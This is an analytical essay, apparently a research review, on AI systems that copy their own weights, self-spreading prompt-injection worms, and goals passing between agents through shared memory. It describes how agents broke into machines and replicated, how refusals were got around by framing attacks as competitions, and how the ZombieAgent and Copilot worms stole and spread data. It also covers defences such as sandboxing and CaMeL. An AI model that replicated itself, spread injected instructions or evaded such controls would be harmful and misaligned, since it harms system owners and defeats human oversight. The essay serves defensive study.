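Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on whether they measure what they claim to, cover all of it, and apply outside the laboratory. They rated the 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as weak evidence against it, so they called the question "speculative". The two results conflict less than this verdict suggests, because the Fudan agent skipped some of the hardest stages that RepliBench covers. The verdict is also out of date, because they considered only models released up to mid-2025.

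In spring 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* added the break-in that earlier experiments lacked. The researchers gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a particular machine and install a working model and the agent software there. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

The study includes GPT-5.4 and several versions of Claude, and it is easy to come away thinking that these models copied themselves. They did not. The agents had no access to GPT's or Claude's weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, a public model that the researchers had placed on the starting machine. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. These are some of the results against the first target:

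| Model directing the agent | Weights it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |

Claude went from 6% to 81% in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 (May 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026). That skill would matter a great deal if a Claude model obtained its own weights, but the experiment did not test whether one could.

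The copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread without human help from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped it. They don't give a success rate for such chains. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, where each step began from a successful copy, the second step worked 9% of the time and the third 6%. These rates again exclude refusals.

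For the reproduction number R to exceed 1, a copy that succeeds one time in three has to try more than three suitable machines on average, and a copy that succeeds 6% of the time has to try about 17. Every target in the experiment had a powerful enough GPU (the kind of processor that runs large models), a single simple flaw and no defences, and the prompt gave its address. Palisade's researchers think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main bottleneck.

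In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent worked out that the Qwen weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of transferring them. The factor of 20 million hardly matters for a public model, because the agent can carry its text files, download the weights when it arrives, and spread much like a personality self-replicator. Size is an obstacle mainly for someone trying to take the unpublished weights of a commercial model.

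*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Toronto, describes the largest experiment so far. Their worm uses a public model, small enough to run on one GPU, to work out an attack for each machine it meets. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on a closed network of 33 virtual machines. It installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines per run, and in some runs the last copies were seven generations removed from the first. Conditions favoured the worm, because each machine had at least one exploitable flaw, every machine could reach every other, and there was no defensive software.

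The worm is designed to carry its model with it and install it wherever it finds a suitable GPU, so that copies on weaker machines can send their queries there. The main runs did not test this. Guan and colleagues designated only five of the 33 machines as GPU machines and, to save hardware, ran the model for all the copies on shared servers outside the network. Only the agent software spread in those runs, not the weights. In a separate test, they gave the worm full access to the five machines in advance, and it installed a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. Spreading and installing the model each worked some of the time, but the study does not show a worm that spread for a week while installing its own model.

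These results weaken one reason to fear weight-level replication, the assumption that a model able to copy its weights must be capable enough to threaten a takeover. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself despite being well behind the frontier. A worm built on such a model could still be very destructive, since the NotPetya worm, which used no AI, caused over $10 billion in damage in 2017. But alignment researchers are most concerned about a frontier model escaping with its own weights, and none of these experiments demonstrates that.

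### Which lessons carry over

Self-spreading prompts and AI systems that copy their own weights might both evolve. If copies differ, and some of the differences help a copy spread and are passed to its descendants, the better spreaders become more common without anyone intending it. Self-spreading prompts can evolve this way because models don't always copy text exactly, and a reworded prompt may still work. The files of a personality self-replicator can too, because agents can edit and even merge them. Weight files can't evolve this way if they are copied exactly, because the copies don't differ.

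*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether weights could evolve if they were copied inexactly. The experiment used tiny networks whose weights encoded both instructions for copying themselves and a controller for a simple game of catching blocks. Each time a network copied itself, some of its weights changed at random. Over as many as 5,000 generations, the networks that could still reproduce improved only from 50% accuracy to between 57% and 60%, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out. Twelve other populations developed a change that disabled mutation, so every later copy was exact and evolution stopped.

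A model can also produce a new one by generating text to train it, which introduces variation. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest language models in use. After about two days on a powerful GPU, the new model had roughly a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on a set of benchmarks. This method is currently far too slow and lossy to sustain evolution in large models.

However, an AI system that copies its own weights also carries text and code, which can change while the weights stay the same. In Palisade's demonstration, each copy passed on the original prompt, and the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get past local security controls. Research on how variants of a self-spreading prompt compete might apply to the instructions and notes that travel with the weights. This is a guess, since neither experiment ran for enough generations to show selection.

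The two threats have less in common when it comes to detection. Defenders can catch a self-spreading prompt by looking for repeated text, as the Morris II filter does, and model providers are well placed to do so because infected agents keep sending them the prompt. Such a filter would not help detect a weight-level replicator. Its signs are large file transfers, new GPU activity and network scanning, and nobody is as well placed to spot them. Hintze expects that the size of a large current model would make its covert spread easy to detect. Palisade's researchers are less confident, because AI companies move large model files all the time and Palisade's agents used several different methods to transfer the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B. They cite an estimate by the security firm Mandiant that the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder, whereas each copy took 30 to 60 minutes.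 The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half its network, and it left obvious traces because its creators had deliberately not taught it to hide.

Shutdown also works differently because a replicator with its own weights doesn't depend on a model provider. If it steals its computing power, it has no hosting account to close either, so the owners of the infected machines have to clean them one by one. Guan and colleagues built their worm so that surviving copies take over the work of any GPU machine that goes offline and can break into cleaned machines again. They recommend segmenting networks, checking every request for access, and patching faster. Cleaning machines quickly lowers R, as it does for prompts, but defenders can learn that from epidemiology without studying prompts.

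Unlike self-spreading prompts, some replicators have to pay their own way. A personality self-replicator needs a server, which may be free, and access to a model, which usually isn't. To pay, it might use its owner's saved card, do odd jobs online, ask for donations or defraud people. Weight-level replicators that rent their hardware have to pay more. Qwen3.6-27B needs one A100 GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year for every copy. Studying personality self-replicators could show how well agents earn such sums and how quickly payment companies cut them off. This would be of little use against the Toronto worm, which runs on stolen GPUs, so further copies cost the attacker nothing.

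Coordination between copies is a better reason to study text. Copies of the Toronto worm reserve targets to avoid interfering with each other, pool the passwords they find, and share GPUs. Guan and colleagues programmed all of this, but escaped copies of a frontier model might also organise themselves by writing to one another, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. Memetic spread among escaped copies would also be harder to deal with, because no developer could clear their memories or audit them again. Research on when one instance believes another's text, acts on it and passes it along would apply both to agents that a developer still controls and to escaped copies.

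### Rehearsing on prompts or on the real thing

Even when a lesson from self-spreading prompts applies to AI systems that copy their own weights, prompts may not be the best place to learn it. They were an obvious substitute when hardly any AI system could copy its weights, but researchers can now study weight copying directly. Palisade did so in more than 1,000 experiments, with models that run on GPUs renting for $1 to $8 an hour.

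Direct study of AI systems that copy their own weights is dangerous, however. Guan and colleagues kept their worm behind four layers of containment, enforced from outside the virtual machines because the worm could disable anything inside them. They left out improvements that would only have made it harder to detect, and withheld much of their method from publication. Self-spreading prompts are safer to study, because a researcher can test how notes spread among agents in a closed environment without building anything that breaks into computers. But these tests can't answer questions about GPUs, network defences or staying on a machine, because a prompt involves none of them.

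A laboratory can't easily rehearse how outside institutions would respond. An outbreak of personality self-replicators on the internet would show whether hosting companies act on warnings, whether model providers share what they see with one another, and how quickly payment services react. The same institutions would be important against a weight-level replicator that rented its machines. They could start preparing before any such outbreak, and researchers could test whether current agents can set up, fund and maintain a copy of themselves, and how often they try without being told to. But most of this work is incident response and policy, in which alignment researchers have no special training.

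The transfer argument therefore gives alignment researchers a reason to study how instances of a model influence one another through text, including text that spreads, but little reason to study email worms as practice for dealing with AI systems that copy their own weights.

### Attackers can copy weights too

Copying weights can be a security failure or an alignment failure, depending on whether a person or the model initiates it. The work should therefore not be divided by giving weights to alignment researchers and prompts to security engineers. In the 2026 Palisade and Toronto studies, a person started every run and told the agent to spread. A criminal could do the same with a public model. Without the criminal there would be no worm, so it is a security failure under the attacker test. Perfect labels would not stop the worm either, because the agent is doing what its own operator asked,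 which is harmful compliance on a large scale. If a frontier model copied itself on its own initiative, that would be an alignment failure, even if it used exactly the same steps.

Alignment researchers can help against a criminal by training models to refuse to attack other machines. In the Palisade experiments, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124. At the third step of the chain, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs. A copy that refuses to attack the next machine ends its branch of the outbreak. But the refusals were inconsistent, and researchers could get around them by presenting the task as a hacking competition or a safety test. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safety training. Refusals are more dependable in a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can also watch for misuse and close accounts.

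A company that finds an unfamiliar model running on one of its servers may not know at first whether a criminal launched it or it escaped from its developer on its own. Either way, the company has to disconnect the machine, change its passwords and look for further copies, and can then close the flaw that let the model in. If the model escaped on its own, its developer also has to find out why it tried to escape and whether the next model will do the same.

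## How neglected the problem is

Calling a problem neglected can mean that few people work on it, that the work would not get done without the next person to join, or that those able to fix it have little reason to. A problem can be neglected in one of these senses but not another. If a handful of people work on a problem that hundreds are about to take up, joining them only brings the results forward a little. More research hardly helps when thousands of engineers are already working on a problem but the owners of vulnerable agents leave the safeguards switched off. How neglected the problem is in each sense also differs between worms that an attacker writes and goals that spread through agents' shared memory without an attacker.

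### Attackers' worms

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, describes two worms from 2024 besides Morris II. In Agent Smith, researchers put one doctored image into the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million, and the image spread to almost all the others as the agents chatted in pairs. In Prompt Infection, agents inside a single system passed a payload to one another. In 2025 Peigne-Lefebvre and others showed malicious instructions passing between cooperating agents, though these agents had very few tools.

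In 2026 researchers turned to the frameworks people use to run autonomous agents. *AgentWorm*, from five universities in China and Singapore, came out in March. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) followed in May and presents a worm that spreads from one framework to another by writing itself into files that agents load later. That makes at least six papers, with three in 2024, one in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. The count excludes the Toronto worm, which spreads by breaking into computers instead of prompting agents.

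Prompt self-replication also has its own entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. According to PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*, an unofficial copy, the entry rates the technique as "demonstrated" and lists three mitigations: filters on the model's inputs and outputs, written guidelines for the model, and model alignment. The only case study is Morris II, a laboratory test from March 2024 labelled "exercise". The copy may be out of date, but a single case study doesn't suggest that many people are adding to the entry.

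Few people specialise in worms. Far more work on prompt injection in general, and their work also slows worms. Besides OpenAI's testers, they include outsiders whom Microsoft pays for finding flaws in its assistant Copilot. The security firm Rubrik received $48,000 for a flaw it reported in February 2026, according to a Japanese article on HeadTopics (2026). The wider security industry is far larger. Cybernews' *Microsoft squashed more bugs this month than in all of 2025* (2026) counts 1,413 vulnerabilities fixed in October 2026, most of them in Windows, against 1,273 reported in all of 2025. Teams that can fix that many have enough engineers, although they may have too few who know how to fix a language model.

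Building another worm would probably add little. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* acknowledges that another group had independently built one for a single platform, using hand-written attacks. Several teams have also found flaws in Copilot. Rubrik and Håkon Måløy found the worm in Copilot for Word, and the firm Cato reported three ways to steal data through Copilot, all of which Microsoft has patched, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). When several groups find similar flaws within months of each other, little would be lost if any one of them had not done the work. Someone who found a defence against the whole class of attack would be much harder to replace.

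### Goals that spread through memory

In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen called the memetic spread of misaligned values "highly under-investigated" compared with scheming that arises in training. He estimated that dozens or hundreds of researchers, some at frontier AI companies, studied that kind of scheming. To his knowledge, none of those companies had mentioned anything like memetic spread in its safety policy or research. A literature search found only a few similar ideas, including Seth Herd's post on how agents with memory might drift from their original values.

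Mallen's count left out some people whose work would help. Researchers who train models to be honest, or who learn to read a model's internal activations, also make it easier to notice a bad idea spreading through a memory bank. He gave special credit to AI control researchers, who look for ways to use a model safely even if it is plotting against its developer. A developer who could do that from the first day would also be safe from a model that began plotting later. The problem was therefore less neglected than it would seem from the number of people explicitly working on it.

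Several groups have studied the problem since. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment, on ideas that lead an agent to persuade other agents of them. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. One of them was instructed to hold a belief and spread it, and could only send messages. Because it is hard to guess which instructions will spread well, another model rewrote them over several generations, and the researchers scored each version by how well it spread. At the end, the researchers told every agent that its context was about to be wiped and gave it one more turn to write in its memory file. They counted an agent as infected only if that file clearly argued for the belief.

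Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. A group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale welfare and started a project on underwater listening stations. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one other, the belief usually spread no further than that agent. Agents with a short warning in their instructions were almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

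*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (October 2026) tests whether a harmful note keeps working over time. A misaligned model writes the note to memory in one session, and after ten unrelated sessions, a model that reads the same memory gets the chance to act on it. In 12 combinations of models and scenarios, a model was more likely to carry out the harmful action if a different model had written the note than if it had written the note itself. In most of these combinations, the model acted nearly every time the researchers planted the note directly. The difficult step was often getting the first model to write the note. An older, weaker model might therefore be able to pass a bad goal to a more capable successor. In one scenario, though, the harmful behaviour stopped after a model in an intervening session added a line calling the remembered prompt malicious.

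There is also theoretical work, such as *Interactive Alignment* (2026), which applies evolutionary game theory to agents that rewrite their own aims. The paper treats the attack on Hugging Face as an early example of goals passing from agent to agent. However, most of those agents more likely had similar goals because they shared a task.

Part of Mallen's claim is out of date, because two of the people who wrote *Mind Viruses* work at Anthropic, and OpenAI published its finding about self-written summary instructions in September 2026. His comparison with scheming from training probably still holds. *Mind Viruses* has four authors, and the METR and Redwood investigation has three. Even if the other groups are larger, perhaps 20 people have worked on this in 2026, many of them for only part of the year. That number is a guess, but the true number would have to be several times higher to reach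 the hundreds at the top of Mallen's range.

The new experiments also don't show what worried Mallen most, a rare disposition growing over months of use. In both, researchers supplied the bad goal, either through an agent's instructions or by starting with a misaligned model. Mallen's remark about safety policies describes those of 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so his remark can't be applied to the current policies without checking them. A policy that mentioned the risk would matter, because a company can publish research on a danger without promising to test for it before a release.

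Mallen expected interest to grow once long-term memory became central to AI products, and he thought research would be more productive then. An additional alignment researcher may therefore only be doing now what others would do later with better models to study. But alignment groups (the Anthropic Fellows Program, METR and Redwood Research) have done much of the existing work. Security engineers usually start with an attacker, so they would have less reason to take up a problem that has none. If alignment researchers left the problem to them, much of the current work would stop.

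### Two disclosures

The third meaning of neglect concerns incentives, and companies' responses to reported flaws give some evidence about them. On 26 September 2025, Zvika Babo of the security firm Radware reported a set of attacks on ChatGPT to OpenAI. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how they work. A user connects ChatGPT to Gmail and asks for help with the inbox, which contains an email with hidden instructions. ChatGPT follows the instructions, looks up private information and sends it to the attacker.

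OpenAI had already forbidden ChatGPT to alter web addresses, to stop attackers from having it add stolen text to the end of a link. Babo got around the rule by supplying a separate web address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening these one after another, exactly as written. In the version that spreads, ChatGPT spells out email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sends the malicious email to each of them.

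ZombieAgent resembles a worm, but it isn't quite a self-spreading prompt, because the attacker's server makes the copies and ChatGPT never has to reproduce the text. Defenders can therefore stop the spread by blocking the route by which data leaves or by taking the server offline, even if the model still follows the email's instructions. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Radware did not explain how, as TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes.

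Microsoft has had more trouble with Copilot for Word, where the model itself copies the instructions into each new document. Måløy (*Context Collapse, Part 3*, 2026) reported the attack on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. A redesigned editing feature, released on 3 April, stopped his original wording, but by 9 April he had a new version that worked. Microsoft asked him to delay publication until 15 July, and on 14 July it moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. On 15 July Måløy reproduced the whole attack on the even newer GPT-5.6. He offered Microsoft another two weeks and published on 28 July, when the attack still worked.

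Microsoft says it has "addressed the findings", according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. This is compatible with Måløy's account if the findings are the particular prompts he sent, since he accepts that the first fix stopped one of them. It doesn't mean that Microsoft has blocked the whole class of attack, and no report of such a fix has come to light since. At the time of publication, The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) had found neither a separate Microsoft advisory nor a CVE, the public reference number that security teams use to track a flaw. Måløy reported no attacks by criminals. The worm also spreads only when somebody drafts or edits with Copilot and the infected file is among the sources.

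Microsoft did not ignore the Word flaw, though it was keen to sell Copilot, which had 30 million paid seats at the time, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. It confirmed Måløy's report within a month, kept in touch with him and tried two different fixes. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Microsoft also fixed another flaw he found, in which a malicious web page planted a false memory in Copilot, for every customer without their having to do anything. That Microsoft fixed the memory flaw but not the Word flaw in the same year suggests that the Word flaw is harder to fix, though Microsoft might have found a better solution had it been willing to restrict what Copilot may read.

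### Who pays when an agent infects others

People are likely to do too little to protect against anything that spreads, because they suffer only part of the damage. When a computer is infected, for example, some of the damage falls on the people it infects next. Economists call this damage to others an externality. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, helped found the economics of information security in the early 2000s by examining incentives of this kind.

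The reproduction number R shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that each infection costs the agent's owner an amount L, and that R is below 1. One infection leads to 1/(1 − R) infections in all, so a safeguard that lowers the chance of the first one by d is worth

dL to the owner, and dL/(1 − R) to everyone together.

Suppose L is $1,000, d is two percentage points and R is 0.9. The safeguard is then worth $20 to the owner and $200 to everyone combined, so an owner who considers only their own losses will refuse to pay $50 for it. A filter that only stops outgoing copies is worth nothing to the owner in this calculation, however much it helps the recipients.

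The gap is smaller if the later victims belong to the same organisation. If a share s of the later infections stays in-house, the safeguard is worth

dL × (1 + sR/(1 − R))

to the owner. With the same numbers, an organisation will pay the $50 once about a sixth of the later infections are its own. In Måløy's example, an employee drafts a financial report from an infected market analysis and a colleague reuses the report, so the company itself bears most of the cost. A worm in Word may therefore be mainly an internal problem for large firms, which have good reason to pay for protection. Microsoft also has an interest in stopping the spread, since many of the people who receive an infected document are its customers too.

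The externality argument applies better to agents that individuals run for themselves and that meet strangers' agents online. *AgentWorm* surveyed public configurations of the framework it attacked, and none of those deployments had switched on the available controls that could break the cycle of infection. The argument predicts this, but other causes are possible. Owners may never have heard of the controls, or may have found that they got in the way.

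Alignment researchers can't do much for an owner who leaves a working control switched off, whatever the reason. The developers of the framework could switch it on by default, and insurers or large customers could insist on it. Microsoft has left a similar choice to its customers. Its fix for Måløy's attack on Outlook works only if they enable a setting that marks external senders. That may be sensible, but it makes protection depend on people who suffer only part of the harm from going without it.

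Liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for the damage one's agent does to others, would correct the incentive directly, but it would be hard to prove who was responsible. An infected Word document can spread the worm without the attacker's original, so the victim may never learn where the infection came from. Måløy suggests that generated documents should carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits. This wouldn't prevent an injection, but it would let investigators trace one. Liability probably couldn't work without a technical standard for these records, which security engineers and standards bodies could write without help from alignment researchers.

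Liability would help less with Copilot for Word, because Microsoft already wanted a fix and didn't have one. It might lead the company to spend more on research, or to limit which documents Copilot may use until the research succeeds. Microsoft wrote in June 2026 that prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary, and that fixed software rules, rather than instructions to the model, should control access to memory. More security staff could build those rules. But if they can't do so without making Copilot much less useful, Microsoft will need a better-trained model, which hiring more security staff won't produce.

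Goals that spread through memory spread mostly among the developer's own agents, so few agents with other owners are infected. The harm can still fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. Liability could work reasonably well in a case like that, because the victim is identifiable and the company keeps records of what its agents did. It would work badly for the gradual spread that Mallen fears, because the developer sees the benefits of shared memory immediately and the danger much later, if at all, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. A regulator could require developers to test for gradual spread before they deploy agents with long-term memory, but somebody first has to design a test that reproduces months of accumulated notes.

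## How much progress extra effort buys

Tractability depends on what counts as solving the problem. Solving prompt injection outright would require agents that never follow a stranger's instructions, however they are worded, and that seems a long way off. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's largest effort to make its models resist such attacks, but still says that robustness "remains far from solved".

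Preventing outbreaks takes much less, because the reproduction number R only has to stay below 1. Even a defence that fails one time in three would end any outbreak in which R had been below 3.

The lower target still allows some harm. An attacker who wants one company's files needs only one successful injection, not an outbreak. Attackers can also start many small outbreaks by sending the prompt to thousands of agents themselves. But with R below 1, the damage stays roughly proportional to the attacker's own effort, as it does with ordinary spam and phishing.

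### How well a worm spreads today

The distance to that target depends on how large R is now. The best evidence on this comes from *AgentWorm*, the study of the OpenClaw framework. The worm gets an OpenClaw agent to add the worm's text to one of the files that define the agent, which the agent treats as authoritative. The agent then reads that text at the start of every session and passes it on to agents it meets in shared chats.

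The researchers tested three routes into an agent: a link to a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a direct message. They combined these with three payloads and five models, and ran 2,250 trials on isolated machines with unmodified OpenClaw. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the text, carried out the payload after a restart, and passed the text on.

The worm succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for the least compliant model to 84% for the most compliant. An earlier version of the paper, which called the worm ClawWorm, tested only one model and reported a success rate of 85%. The worm succeeded most often through add-ons, at 82%, because agents tended to trust the setup instructions that came with them.

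These rates are still slightly too low for estimating R, because a worm can spread even if its payload fails. On the four models the researchers used to test defences, 65% of trials succeeded overall, but the agent passed the text on in 76%.

The researchers also tested the worm on chains of up to five agents. It spread from one agent to the next 96% of the time through add-ons, 86% through web pages and 74% through direct messages. At 74% per hop, only about 22% of chains would reach the fifth agent. A web page or add-on stays the same however many agents recommend it, but each model rewrites a direct message before sending it on. In the earlier version's experiments, a message that began as an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and its steps became vaguer.

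The message can still spread despite this fading. An agent that sends it to five others, with a 74% chance of infecting each, infects more than three of them on average. Attackers may also learn to avoid the fading, since *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports an automated search for prompts that keep their effect when agents summarise or paraphrase them.

The AgentWorm paper estimates R by multiplying the number of agents each infected agent contacts by the success rate, which gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for five contacts and the most compliant model. It also reports a simulation of 40,000 agents that could be reinfected after being cleaned. When owners cleaned 5% of the infected agents each cycle, the share infected settled at 95% to 97%. Cleaning half of them each cycle lowered it to between 37% and 58%, depending on the model. With the average success rate, the worm died out only if owners cleaned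 half the infected agents each cycle and each agent had just one contact.

The estimate of 4.2 assumes that every contact runs a vulnerable agent. If only 23% did, R would be just under 1. The researchers also note that people in real chats might notice the suspicious requests, and that other messages would compete for the agent's attention. R for a worm like this could therefore be above or below 1, depending mostly on how many vulnerable agents talk to one another.

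### Limits built into the software

The earlier version of the paper proposed four defences:

1. Divide the model's context into trusted and untrusted zones, and screen text from chats before it can influence the agent's reasoning.
2. Scan every change to the agent's core files for signs of self-copying, and refuse to load a file without a cryptographic tag from its owner.
3. Let a separate program, instead of the model, decide whether each tool call is allowed, and ask a person to confirm the risky ones.
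4. Review add-ons before publication, require publishers to sign them, and run them with limited permissions.

In the later version, the researchers tested controls that OpenClaw already includes, not these proposals. Restricting shell commands, the commands an agent can run on its computer, reduced successful payloads to zero. But the agent still passed the worm on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction, because it edits its own files through a different tool. An owner with this restriction would see nothing wrong while the agent infected others.

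Sandboxing stopped the worm completely. It confines the agent's tools to a disposable container, so any change to the core files disappears when the session ends, even if the model followed the worm's instructions. The strictest written rules that the researchers found in public templates only reduced the worm's overall success rate from 65% to 37%.

A sandbox may not stop a prompt that instructs the agent to forward it immediately, because that prompt doesn't need a file. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* includes a test of this kind on an unnamed framework. The worm still spread when file writing was switched off, though it did not persist, and it persisted without spreading when only messaging was switched off. Switching off both functions prevented spread and persistence but also left the agent unable to do its normal work.

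The same paper presents a more selective defence. It targets cases where an agent saves outside text, the text later returns to the model's context, and the model then does something risky. The defence breaks this sequence at a different point for each kind of text.

- The agent cannot edit the core files that set its identity and policies. Only an administrator can update them.
- The software labels any ordinary file that outside text may have influenced, and will not load it into the model's context while the model can take risky actions. A program that only checks the file and returns an error code may still read it.
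- The agent can propose entries for its long-term memory, but the software accepts only those in a fixed format, from an allowed source, with limited authority and lifetime. Free-form instructions fail the check.
- The agent can read emails and web pages, but afterwards it needs approval for risky actions until the software resets its context or an outside check clears it.

The paper proves that under this defence no attacker's text can complete the sequence, because the software blocks the text from loading if it comes from a saved file, and blocks the action that would save it or send it on if it has just arrived from outside. Anything the model writes after reading outside text inherits the label, so passing the text through several files or agents does not remove the label.

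The proof assumes that the software detects every such reading and every risky action, and that it can tell from the start which files are verified as clean and which came from users or outside sources. It also assumes that labels survive between sessions and that the model cannot remove them itself. The theorem does not cover a product that lets its agent write to the disk by an unmonitored route.

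The researchers tried the defence on one framework, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They report that ordinary work continued, but they have not yet published how much the defence slowed the agent down. The slowdown could be large, because sending a message to another agent or an outside system counts as risky. An email assistant reads strangers' text all day, so it would need its owner's approval for almost every reply. The owner may start approving requests without reading them, which would undo the guarantee. Approvals are already unpopular among OpenClaw's users. *AgentWorm* cites one who downgraded after finding that they took up 20 to 30 minutes a day.

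The check on memory would also affect notes that a model writes on its own initiative. An instance could not leave a free-form appeal for later instances to read, so the check would help against the memetic spread that Mallen fears. But it would also exclude useful notes, and the paper concedes that memory would become less expressive.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and others presented in 2025, goes further by changing how the agent plans its work. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts clearly. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the applications, has them summarised and sends Julie the result. A second model, which has no tools, reads the applications and writes the summary. An interpreter runs the program and labels every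 value with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the owner's rules.

An instruction hidden in an application can spoil the summary, but however cleverly it is worded, it cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it.

CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions better than the content it handles. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating the two models does not by itself stop an attacker from manipulating the data that passes between the planned steps. In Morris II, the self-spreading prompt traveled inside a reply that the assistant was supposed to write. Under CaMeL, the model without tools might still copy the prompt into a reply, and the program would send it as planned. The owner's rules could keep private data out of the reply, but the prompt would still spread until it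 reached an agent without this protection. CaMeL should therefore limit the damage these prompts do more reliably than it limits their spread.

Protecting each agent separately is also not enough when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used three agents, each using CaMeL, to summarise job applications. They hid an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent treated the summary as untrusted data but included it in a request to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and planned an extra email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

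Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. They tested the fix with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and none with the two channels. Success rates without CaMeL differed widely between models, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5.

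The separation makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, protecting the agents separately lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the two channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models lose less, probably because they plan a task better before seeing the material.

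Some of the drawback will remain however good the models get. If a user asks an agent to carry out the requests in her manager's latest email, the agent can't choose its actions without reading the email. Agents that take assignments from one another have the same difficulty. A developer can let them trust certain senders, but then an infected sender can give them instructions.

### Training models to resist

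Model-level defences avoid this trade-off if they work, because a model that recognises an injection can read anything and act on what it reads. OpenAI's GPT-Red project is the largest published attempt to train models to do this.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, by self-play, in which the attacker and several defending models learn by competing. In each round, GPT-Red receives a setting, a place where it can put text, and a goal. For instance, it might control the body of one email and try to make an assistant reveal private data. It can test and revise drafts against the defender before submitting a final attack. It gets a reward if the attack works, while the defender gets one for resisting and still completing its user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power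 as OpenAI's recent models needed for their own reinforcement learning. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

In one test, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's announcement of the project, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attacks that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

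OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times less often on its hardest benchmark than its best production model from four months earlier. OpenAI does not name the older model in the announcement. The Hacker News (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 was less than three months old at the time. The benchmark measures direct injections, in which a user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions, whereas self-spreading prompts reach an agent through the material it reads.

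OpenAI's own measurements for indirect injections are also good, though less uniform. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios copied from a public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The Decoder puts the figure at 3.8% and points out that many attacks would still get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. OpenAI also kept some strong attacks and whole areas of work out of the training. In tests on these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, although errors in the tests may have lowered some scores. OpenAI says the training did not reduce the model's other abilities.

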